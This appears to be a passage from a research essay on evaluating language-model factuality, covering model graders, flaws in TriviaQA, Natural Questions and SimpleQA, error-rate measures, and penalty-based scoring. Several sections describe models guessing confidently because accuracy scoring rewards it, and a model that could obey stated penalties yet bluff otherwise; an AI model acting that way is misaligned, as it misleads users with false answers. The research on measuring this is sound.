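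Reference answers make grading much more accurate, even though they are incomplete. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a grader on telling correct answers from invented ones. The grader's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, was 0.919 with the reference answer and 0.645 without it or any other evidence. Guessing would give 0.5. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), three graders judged answers to questions about solar cells without seeing the reference answers. They accepted between 11% and 58% of the wrong answers and rejected between 22% and 41% of the correct ones.

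A cheap model may be good enough to grade answers if it has the answer key. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had cheap and expensive models grade answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations and found practically no difference between their marks. Removing the official answer for 12 of the questions made the graders agree less with one another and raised the average mark by 7% of full marks.

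Earlier research had found that model graders favour long answers and answers from their own model family, but Lin found no sign of either preference when graders worked from a marking scheme. The experiment was small and had no human graders, so it shows that the model graders agreed with each other, but not that their grades were correct.

Fluent detail misled earlier graders. Kamalloo and colleagues examined 86 InstructGPT replies that people had judged wrong and found that 47 contained claims no source supported. When used as graders, InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47 and GPT-4 accepted 9. As a result, the InstructGPT grader scored the model nine points higher without examples in its prompt than with them, although human judges had ranked the version with examples higher.

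A grader may also ignore the key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to Natural Questions items with wrong ones and told graders to mark replies against them. When the replacement was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell by 37 points, mostly because it rejected replies that matched the new key. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 3 points. A firmer instruction to follow the key reduced GPT-4o's drop to 22.5 points. Ignoring a real key can help when an entry is wrong, because the grader may use its own knowledge to accept a correct reply. But the score then depends partly on that knowledge, and a grader with outdated knowledge may reject a correct reply that matches an up-to-date key.

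Some researchers now use several graders. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), for example, uses the majority verdict of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This guards against the quirks of any one grader, but not against an error that all three share, such as rejecting a good synonym because the answer key omits it. The researchers found missing synonyms in their key only when many models kept giving the same unlisted answer.

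### Ten replies and three scores

In this invented example, a tester asks ten chat models the palace question, with "the Imperial Family" as the only reference answer. The model grader accepts equivalent wording and ignores details that the question did not ask for. The last column shows whether each reply contains any false statement.

| Reply | Exact match | Containment | Model grader | Falsehood |
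|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Imperial Family | pass | pass | pass | no |
| Imperial family. | pass | pass | pass | no |
| Japan's Imperial Family lives there. | fail | pass | pass | no |
| The Emperor of Japan | fail | fail | pass | no |
| Emperor Naruhito and his family | fail | fail | pass | no |
| The Imperial Family, who moved there from Osaka | fail | pass | pass | yes |
| The Imperial Family. The palace survived the war undamaged. | fail | pass | pass | yes |
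| The prime minister. The Imperial Family left in 1947. | fail | pass | fail | yes |
| The prime minister | fail | fail | fail | yes |
| I don't know. | fail | fail | fail | no |
| **Score** | **20%** | **60%** | **70%** | **4 of 10** |

The model grader best measures whether the models answered the question, but it passes two of the four replies that contain a falsehood. Subtracting the containment score from 100% gives 40%, which matches the true share of replies with a falsehood only by coincidence. Containment fails two true answers and an admission of ignorance, and it passes three of the four replies that contain a falsehood.

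## Checking the questions

Even a perfect grader gives a misleading score if the questions or the answer key are flawed. In TriviaQA and Natural Questions, some test questions repeat questions from the training set, and most are about well-known subjects. Both make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Many questions also have more than one right answer, and some answers have changed since annotators recorded them, so a correct answer can be marked wrong.

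### Questions repeated from the training set

Each collection is split into questions for training a system and questions for testing it, and no question appears word for word in both sets. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, looked for test questions that reword a training question. They drew 1,000 test questions from each collection and had annotators compare each one with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. About a third reworded a training question, 32.5% in Natural Questions and 33.6% in TriviaQA, and most pairs differed by only a word or two. For example, "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" is in the test set, and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" is in the training set.

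Answers recurred more often still. For 63.6% of the test questions in Natural Questions and 71.7% of those in TriviaQA, the answer was also the answer to some training question. Lewis and colleagues scored several systems separately on questions with and without these overlaps. The table gives their exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions, in percent:

| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only answer repeated | Neither repeated |
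|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters (from memory) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (from memory) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder (searches Wikipedia) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The program in the last row only looks up the closest training question, yet it scored slightly higher than BART, a language model trained on the same questions. T5 did better, but roughly 70% of its correct answers were to repeated questions. Its accuracy on the other two-thirds of the test works out to about 16%.

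This inflation affects models that researchers have trained on the training set, as Roberts and colleagues did with T5. A current chat model may instead have been trained on the questions during *pretraining*, its first round of training on a huge body of text. Both collections have been public for years, and TriviaQA's questions originally came from quiz websites. Lewis and colleagues did not examine pretraining text, so their figure of one-third does not measure how much of a modern model's score comes from this source. Outsiders can rarely find out, because few developers publish their pretraining text.

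A closed-book test is supposed to measure what a model has retained, so it is fair for the model to have learned the facts in pretraining. But a model that has memorised a question may be able to answer it only in the quiz writer's wording. Testers can check for this by asking about the same fact in several ways, as Calderon and colleagues did.

### Questions with several right answers

The first Harry Potter film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in British and American cinemas on 16 November. Either date could answer a Google user's question about when the film came out. If the answer key has only one of them, a model that gives the other is marked wrong.

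*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) measured how common it is for questions to have more than one plausible answer. Paid annotators researched 14,042 items from the open version of Natural Questions, listed every plausible answer they could find on Wikipedia, and reworded the question to fit each answer. In the test portion, 56% of the questions had at least two answers. In the training portion, only 47% did, probably because a single annotator worked on each question and missed some answers.

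The ambiguity is often hard to see without research. In a sample of 100 items, 39% could refer to more than one event. One was about the season in which a couple in the TV series *Grey's Anatomy* got married, but they had an informal wedding in season 5 and a legal one in season 7. Another 27% did not specify what to count, such as whether a special counts as an episode, and 23% used a name that fits more than one person or thing. For instance, a question about the career record of the American footballer Clay Matthews could refer to the father or the son.

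Ambiguity lowers scores, particularly on Natural Questions. Lewis and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 accepted answers per question in that set, compared with 13.7 in TriviaQA, which accepts every listed alias of the right name. This difference probably explains part of the large gap between GPT-5.2's scores on the two sets. Human annotators who answered the same Natural Questions test question gave matching answers only 49.2% of the time. Min and colleagues attribute this largely to ambiguity, but they compared the exact text, so two wordings of the same answer also counted as a disagreement.

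Someone who treats every failed question as a falsehood will therefore count some true statements as false. A model can also get full marks for giving the father's record without saying which Clay Matthews it means, although that answer could mislead a user who was asking about the son. Exact match would fail the most helpful reply, which would give both figures or ask which man the user means.

### Answers that have gone out of date

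The reference answers in Natural Questions date from about 2018. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, estimate that roughly 16.5% of the questions in the open version have answers that depend on when or where someone asks them. In one of their examples, the player with the most three-point shots in the NBA was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) reports that for 157 of 322 such questions, the answer changed between 2018 and 2021.

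The effect on the whole test is much smaller, because most questions concern facts that do not change. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers can change, then ran automated web searches in July 2025 to find the current answers:

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer can change | 2.22% | 10.19% |
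| Share of those with an outdated key | 37.05% | 24.19% |
| Outdated share of all questions | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a considerable portion of the benchmarks is outdated, but this applies only to the time-sensitive questions. The last row, the product of the other two, is more relevant for interpreting an overall score. The researchers checked 105 of the search results by hand and found about 10% inaccurate, so some of the apparent changes behind even these small figures may be search errors.

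They also report that GPT-4o-mini lost credit for giving a current answer on 24.06% of the time-sensitive items in Natural Questions. That seems too high. Only 24.19% of the answer keys were outdated, so the model would have had to give the current answer in nearly every such case, yet it did so for only 37% of the time-sensitive questions overall. More likely, the automatic comparison sometimes treated two wordings of the same answer as different.

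With an outdated answer key, a model loses points for giving the current answer and gains them for repeating the old one. On Natural Questions, this could shift a comparison between an older and a newer model by a few points at most, which matters only when their scores are close. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) points out that even later test sets built around time usually classify information as current or outdated, without estimating how quickly each answer is likely to change.

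### Famous facts and rare ones

Quiz writers and people searching Google tend to ask about widely covered subjects. Those subjects appear often in a language model's training data, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on obscure ones.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions made from facts in Wikidata, a public database. The researchers had noticed that famous subjects often dominate Natural Questions, so they measured each subject's fame by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Models did better on more famous subjects for almost every type of question. On the 4,000 least famous subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly, one with 20 billion answered 16%, and GPT-3 answered 19%. Some of these correct answers may have been guesses, since a person's name can hint at their nationality.

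Larger models were clearly better only on the better-known subjects. So at the time, a model's score on Natural Questions could rise almost entirely because it got more famous facts right, while it still got rare ones wrong about as often as before.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when the count was around 10 and more than 55% when it was around 10,000. Most TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 such documents. The count is a rough measure of how often the training text states a fact, because only a third of 300 sampled documents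 contained enough information to answer the question.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are inherently harder. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest linked documents, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting all the documents they had linked to a sample of TriviaQA questions, about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse on questions about facts that had been common before the deletion, but the deletion made little difference for facts that had always been rare, because both models did poorly on them.

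### Facts that appear only once

Errors would be concentrated among rare facts even if the training text contained no mistakes. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem discussed earlier more simply. For arbitrary facts, a well-calibrated pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

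Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text does not include that birthday. The next birthday from the same source is in much the same position as the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance that the training text does not include it. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate and use it to judge how much a sample has missed.

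If a birthday is missing from the training text, the model has no basis for favoring any date, so a guess is right about one time in 365. The model could decline to answer, but pretraining teaches it to imitate the text, and a calibrated model gives dates about as often as the text does. It therefore answers about 19.9% of all birthday questions with a wrong date, which is almost all of the 20% whose answers are missing from the text.

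The formal proof, in the article's supplement, instead uses the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. For a birthday that never appeared in the text, any sorting rule is wrong half the time on average, so the missing 20% contributes an error rate of 10%. Kalai and colleagues show separately that a calibrated model's rate of false statements is about twice its sorting error rate, which brings the figure back to 20%. The supplement also describes a procedure that comes very close to this minimum by memorising every birthday in the text and picking random dates for the rest. No proof could therefore raise the minimum much above 20%.

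The rule is of little use for a test like TriviaQA, because few of its facts appear only once in training text. Where none do, the minimum error rate is zero. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about country capitals, which appear so often that models rarely get them wrong. Before any further training, a model could therefore score 90% on TriviaQA and still invent a fifth of the birthdays people ask it for.

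Frequent mention of a fact does not guarantee that a model will state it accurately either. Books and articles tend to be cited in many places, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts repeat. They began with very simple models that predict each item in a film record, such as the director or year, from the item before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records the models produced rose from about 0 to about 50%. The share of false records rose less because calibration also got worse, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the minimum.

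Miao and Kearns trained small language models on made-up biographies. They measured how often the models wrote false biographies unprompted and how often the models failed to correctly complete a prompt such as a name followed by "birthday is". In one experiment with the smallest version of T5, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. This reduced hallucination by roughly 40%, while accuracy on the prompts stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly, but hallucination remained high.

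In this experiment, hallucination changed a great deal while question-answering accuracy barely changed. The 40% figure does not apply to other models. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chat models, repetition late in training increased hallucination, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8–10%.

### Choosing questions that models fail

As models improve, faults in a test cause a growing share of their apparent errors. Suppose 3 questions in 100 have a wrong answer in the key, so a correct reply is marked wrong. These questions account for 3 of the 50 failures of a model that scores 50%, but 3 of the 6 failures of a model that scores 94%. At that point the test is saturated, because a further gain may reflect faults in the key as much as better knowledge.

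OpenAI built SimpleQA to be harder. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* describes how the company's trainers, who write and judge material for its models, wrote the questions. The rules were meant to prevent ambiguous questions and answers that go out of date. Trainers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both Chicago and the name of a law firm would be correct. They had to ask for either the city or the company. Questions about a television series that was still running had to specify the season.

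The trainer then looked at replies from four OpenAI models, usually all versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second trainer answered the question independently. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers disagreed or if the trainers' sources all came from one website. This left 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

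When OpenAI had a person answer 1,000 of the questions, 41 of the answers actually disagreed with the key. In 13 cases the person had given an incomplete answer or misread a source. The other 28 exposed faults in the questions, so the developers estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. One question asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at an exhibition in Vancouver, but it had appeared there in both 2014 and 2015.

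Selecting for difficulty tends to raise the share of faulty questions. For example, a test's designers might start with 1,000 candidate questions, 10 of which have a wrong answer key. A model answers 90% of the 990 sound questions correctly and fails the other 99. It also appears to fail the 10 faulty ones, because its correct answers don't match the key. If the designers keep only these 109 failures, the faulty share rises from 1% to 9%. The model would score zero on the new test, despite answering about 90% of the original questions correctly.

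OpenAI's rule was milder, since it required only one wrong reply out of four, and the second trainer caught many bad questions. Scores are still far below those on TriviaQA. When Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the questions correctly, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37%. These results show progress on obscure facts. Kandpal and colleagues' 2022 extrapolation that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare questions now looks far too pessimistic.

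### Repairing the harder test

Haas and colleagues at Google found further problems in SimpleQA. No fewer than 119 of its questions ask when some municipality in Colombia was founded, probably because one trainer had found an easy way to produce hard questions. Dates make up a third of all the answers, so a model that is weak on dates loses more marks than it would on a balanced test. Haas and colleagues cut the set down to 1,000 questions, which they named SimpleQA Verified, and recorded how each step changed the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro:

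| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Drop questions whose sources restrict AI developers' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
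| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop questions that leading models all answered | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly every question, so its score is close to its accuracy on all questions.

Resolving the conflicts and allowing ranges for numbers raised the score by 4.4 points, which suggests that errors in the answer key had caused some correct answers to be marked wrong. In the last step, Haas and colleagues removed 73 easy questions to leave developers room for improvement, which lowered the score by 2.8 points. The model was the same throughout, so the final score of 55.6 partly reflects how hard the researchers wanted the test to be.

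How questions are selected can also affect how models rank. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Of the 13 models they later tested, only GPT-4o and two newer Claude models scored significantly lower on the new set than on the original. This is probably because the selection favored questions that GPT-4o had failed and that the successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also likely to fail. A fairer comparison would use models that weren't used in the selection, or questions chosen without looking at models' answers.

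A difficult test can compare how much models know about obscure subjects, but it cannot measure the error rate in ordinary use. Few users ask about obscure engineering prizes, so GPT-5's 49% does not mean that about half of what it tells people is wrong. The test also doesn't give the error rate for people who do ask such questions if their chatbot can search the web, because Haas and colleagues report that models with access to tools such as search answered almost all of the 1,000 questions correctly.

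## Separating wrong answers from declined ones

Accuracy counts wrong and declined answers alike, so a reader who wants to know how often a model was wrong also needs to know how often it attempted an answer. If every reply is correct, wrong or declined, the three are linked by simple arithmetic:

wrong = attempted − correct

Each term is a share of all the questions asked. A model that attempts 90 of 100 questions and answers 60 correctly has answered 30 wrongly.

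When every model answers every question, the wrong-answer share is 100% minus accuracy, so each percentage point of accuracy gained means one fewer wrong answer per 100 questions. The five models that Sadi and colleagues tested came close to this on clear questions, where nearly all their failures were wrong answers.

Accuracy alone is not enough to compare how often models give wrong answers when they attempt different numbers of questions. If one model attempts 40 more questions out of 100 than another and gets 10 more right, it has higher accuracy but also gives 30 more wrong answers.

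Accuracy alone still sets an upper limit on the share of wrong answers. GPT-5.2's score of 90.8% on TriviaQA means that, grading errors aside, it answered at most 9.2% of the questions wrongly, however often it declined. A score of 40% on a harder test is compatible with any wrong-answer share from zero to 60%. The limit is therefore tighter on easy tests, but faults in the answer key also make up the largest part of the apparent errors on those tests.

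### Three error rates

Researchers report wrong answers as a share of three different totals:

- Wrong-answer share = wrong ÷ all questions
- Error rate when attempting = wrong ÷ (correct + wrong)
- Conditional hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + declined)

The benchmark AA-Omniscience uses the last of these. Three invented models, each asked 100 questions, show how far apart the rates can be:

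| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong-answer share | Error rate when attempting | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 14% | 25% |
| C | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 100% |

A gives four times as many wrong answers as B at the same accuracy. C gives as many wrong answers as B, but its conditional hallucination rate is four times as high because it never declines. That rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It doesn't measure how often users get wrong answers overall, and even a very knowledgeable model can have a rate of 100%.

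Someone about to ask a question would want the wrong-answer share, which is the chance of getting a false answer, while someone who already has an answer would want the error rate when attempting, which is the chance that the answer is false. None of the rates is informative alone. For example, a model that declines every question has a wrong-answer share and a conditional hallucination rate of zero, and its error rate when attempting is undefined.

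### SimpleQA's results in 2024

OpenAI designed SimpleQA to separate wrong answers from declined ones. One example question in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, despite the hedge. Advice to look the answer up online counts as not attempted. SimpleQA's wrong answers therefore include some tentative guesses, which are not hallucinations if the term means confident falsehoods.

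The developers tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The first three columns below give their published results in percent, and the last two follow from them:

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Error rate when attempting | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 53.0 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 98.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 55.5 | 50.8 |
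| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 61.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 99.0 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 28.5 | 63.4 | 88.7 | 69.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 75.0 | 19.3 | 77.2 | 20.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 79.4 | 20.7 |

GPT-4o-mini was more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku, answering 8.6% of all questions correctly compared with 5.1%, but it also gave far more wrong answers (90.5% compared with 19.6%). Between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, however, higher accuracy came with fewer wrong answers. Both attempted about 99% of the questions, and GPT-4o had 29.6 percentage points more correct answers and 29.7 points fewer wrong ones.

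Across the eight models, accuracy has a rank correlation of about +0.36 with the wrong-answer share, so the more accurate models tended to give slightly more wrong answers. Accuracy would need a strong negative correlation to be a good proxy here. It was a better guide to how often a model was correct when it attempted an answer, with a rank correlation of about +0.71.

Eight models are weak evidence, because a rank correlation among so few has to reach about 0.74 in either direction before chance alone would produce it less than one time in twenty. The result also depends on which company made the models. Among OpenAI's four, accuracy and the wrong-answer share have a correlation of −0.8, and a negative correlation is expected if accuracy is a good proxy. Among Anthropic's four, the correlation is +0.6, because the weaker Claude models declined three-quarters of the questions. Four models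 are far too few to establish a pattern for either company, but the table does show by example that a more accurate model can be wrong much more often.

Separating wrong answers from declined ones doesn't settle which model is better. Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview gave about 14 more correct answers per 100 questions and 12 more wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses L points and a declined one scores zero, o1-preview scores higher as long as L is below 1.15. It would therefore suit a pub quiz team, for whom wrong answers do little harm, but probably not a pharmacist.

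### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy scoring sets L to zero, so a wrong answer scores the same as a declined one. Guessing can therefore never lower a model's expected accuracy, and a guess at something like an unknown birthday is occasionally right. Kalai and colleagues argue that this causes hallucination to persist after pretraining, because developers choose their data and training methods partly based on such scores.

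A penalty changes the calculation. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Declining scores zero, so with a penalty of L for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Offering credit for declining has the same effect. If an "I don't know" earns three-quarters of a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, the threshold is again 75%.

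Some scores that appear to discourage guessing do so only weakly. SimpleQA summarizes each model's results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on those it attempted. SimpleQA acknowledges that a model can raise a low F-score by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure, but guessing can help at lower confidence too. The F-score equals twice the correct share divided by one plus the attempted share, so an extra guess helps on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, would have gained from any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right.

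Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, mostly for mathematics, science, programming or following instructions, to see how common the incentive is. Nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The other, WildBench, grades chat replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair reply with a factual error might earn 5 or 6.

### Two small OpenAI models

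Models with similar accuracy can give wrong answers at very different rates. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues published SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini. The older model was slightly more accurate, at 24% against 22%, but it was wrong on 75% of questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and declined 52%.

The *Nature* article has a fresh run of the two models, in which the gap was even wider. It also includes a condition in which the prompt told the models to make their best guess:

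| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-5-mini was the more accurate model once both guessed, so its lower score on the plain questions came from declining more often, not from being less able to answer. With the instruction, it attempted about 62 more questions in 100 and gave about 6 more correct answers and 56 more wrong ones. Only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction, so it had mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong.

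These figures also show that the share of wrong answers depends on the prompt as well as the model. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini gets more than three-quarters of SimpleQA wrong, but that result is little guide to how it behaves when a user asks a question without that instruction.

The comparison also complicates the claim that accuracy scores drive development. OpenAI released a model that declined more questions than its predecessor and therefore scored lower on accuracy, so developers can evidently resist the pressure to favor guessing.

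### Training on different rewards

More direct evidence comes from training the same model under different scoring rules. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several replies to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) explains that when one reply is wrong and another admits ignorance, a right-or-wrong rule gives both the same score, so the model learns nothing from the difference. A three-way rule that gives 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer favors the admission.

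Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compared these rules on an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta's Llama 3.1 family. They trained it on Natural Questions and tested it on new questions from that set and on TriviaQA. Results are in percent:

| Training | Natural Questions: correct | wrong | declined | TriviaQA: correct | wrong | declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt allows declining | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 71.6 | 27.1 | 1.3 |
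| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 76.8 | 23.2 | 0.0 |
| +1 correct, 0 declined, −1 wrong | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 61.4 | 6.3 | 32.3 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 67.9 | 8.6 | 23.5 |

Rewarding only correct answers eliminated declining, as the incentive argument predicts, but it did not increase wrong answers. On Natural Questions, the share of wrong answers fell by 11.6 percentage points because the model attempted 6 percentage points more of the questions and got 17.6 points more right. Training for accuracy can reduce falsehoods when it improves recall by more than it increases guessing.

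It still left far more wrong answers than the three-way rule did. The model trained with a penalty had lower accuracy than the untrained one on both tests, although it gave only about a fifth as many wrong answers. A developer who chose among these four versions by accuracy would pick one that was wrong on 43.7% of Natural Questions over two that were wrong on less than 17%.

Gao and colleagues also found that the penalty in the three-way rule often taught a model to decline nearly everything. Early in training, many groups of replies contain wrong answers and refusals but no correct answer. Declining always earns the highest reward in these groups, so the model learns to decline more often. KARL avoids this by rewarding a refusal only if none of the model's replies to the question was correct, and penalizing it otherwise. Compared with the untrained model, KARL raised accuracy on Natural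 Questions by 4 points and cut wrong answers by 38.6 points, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 3.7 points.

Other experiments show a similar trade-off. After the training described in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model declined 55.2% of PopQA's questions, many of which concern obscure subjects. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy fell slightly. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model on mathematics problems with different penalties for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model answered 11.4% of the problems incorrectly and hardly ever declined. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers to 6.25% and lowered accuracy by about one point. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined about a third of the problems.

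### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the prompt so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. They tested it on SimpleQA with four frontier models and a method for reducing hallucination. In this method, the model answers each question twice. It gives the first answer if the two agree and otherwise says that it doesn't know.

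Each cell in the table below gives the result without the check, then with it. The wrong-answer share is accuracy minus the score with an unstated penalty of 1, since each wrong answer subtracts one point from that score.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Score at L = 1, penalty unstated | Score at L = 1, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
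| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so anyone judging it by accuracy would reject it. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 10 points. With the penalty stated, the check raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

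The check raised scores about as much or more when the prompt did not mention the penalty, so penalizing errors was enough to make the check worthwhile. Stating the penalty mainly helped models without the check. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, because they declined more of the questions they would have got wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the check improved accuracy slightly when the prompt specified no penalty for errors, from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro. In that condition, however, they asked the model to pick the better of its two answers and never to decline. The check that lowered accuracy used a different method, so this result does not show that the original check leaves accuracy unchanged under an open rubric.

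At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have scored higher by declining every question, even though in all but one case they became more cautious as the stated threshold rose.

The authors concede that ordinary questions have an advantage as a test, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they use a chatbot. A model could follow stated penalties perfectly and still bluff whenever the user doesn't mention one. The share of wrong answers on ordinary questions is therefore more relevant to everyday use, while an open rubric tests whether a model can adjust its caution when asked.

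### Whether models respond to the penalty

Later experiments cast doubt on how far models can adjust to penalties for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions from tests of school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The prompts stated penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong.

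*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with penalties between 0.1 and 100. The tests included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Telling the models to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kalai and colleagues, whose models declined more as the stakes rose. The questions may be part of the reason, since a model might detect that it lacks information about an obscure prize more easily than it detects a mistake in its own calculation. The wording also differed, because Kalai and colleagues told the models the threshold, while the other two groups stated a penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. But Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small trial that used penalties, so wording may not explain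 much of the conflict.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) examined the wording more closely. The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. When the rule was phrased as Kalai and colleagues phrase it, with a 75% threshold, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%.

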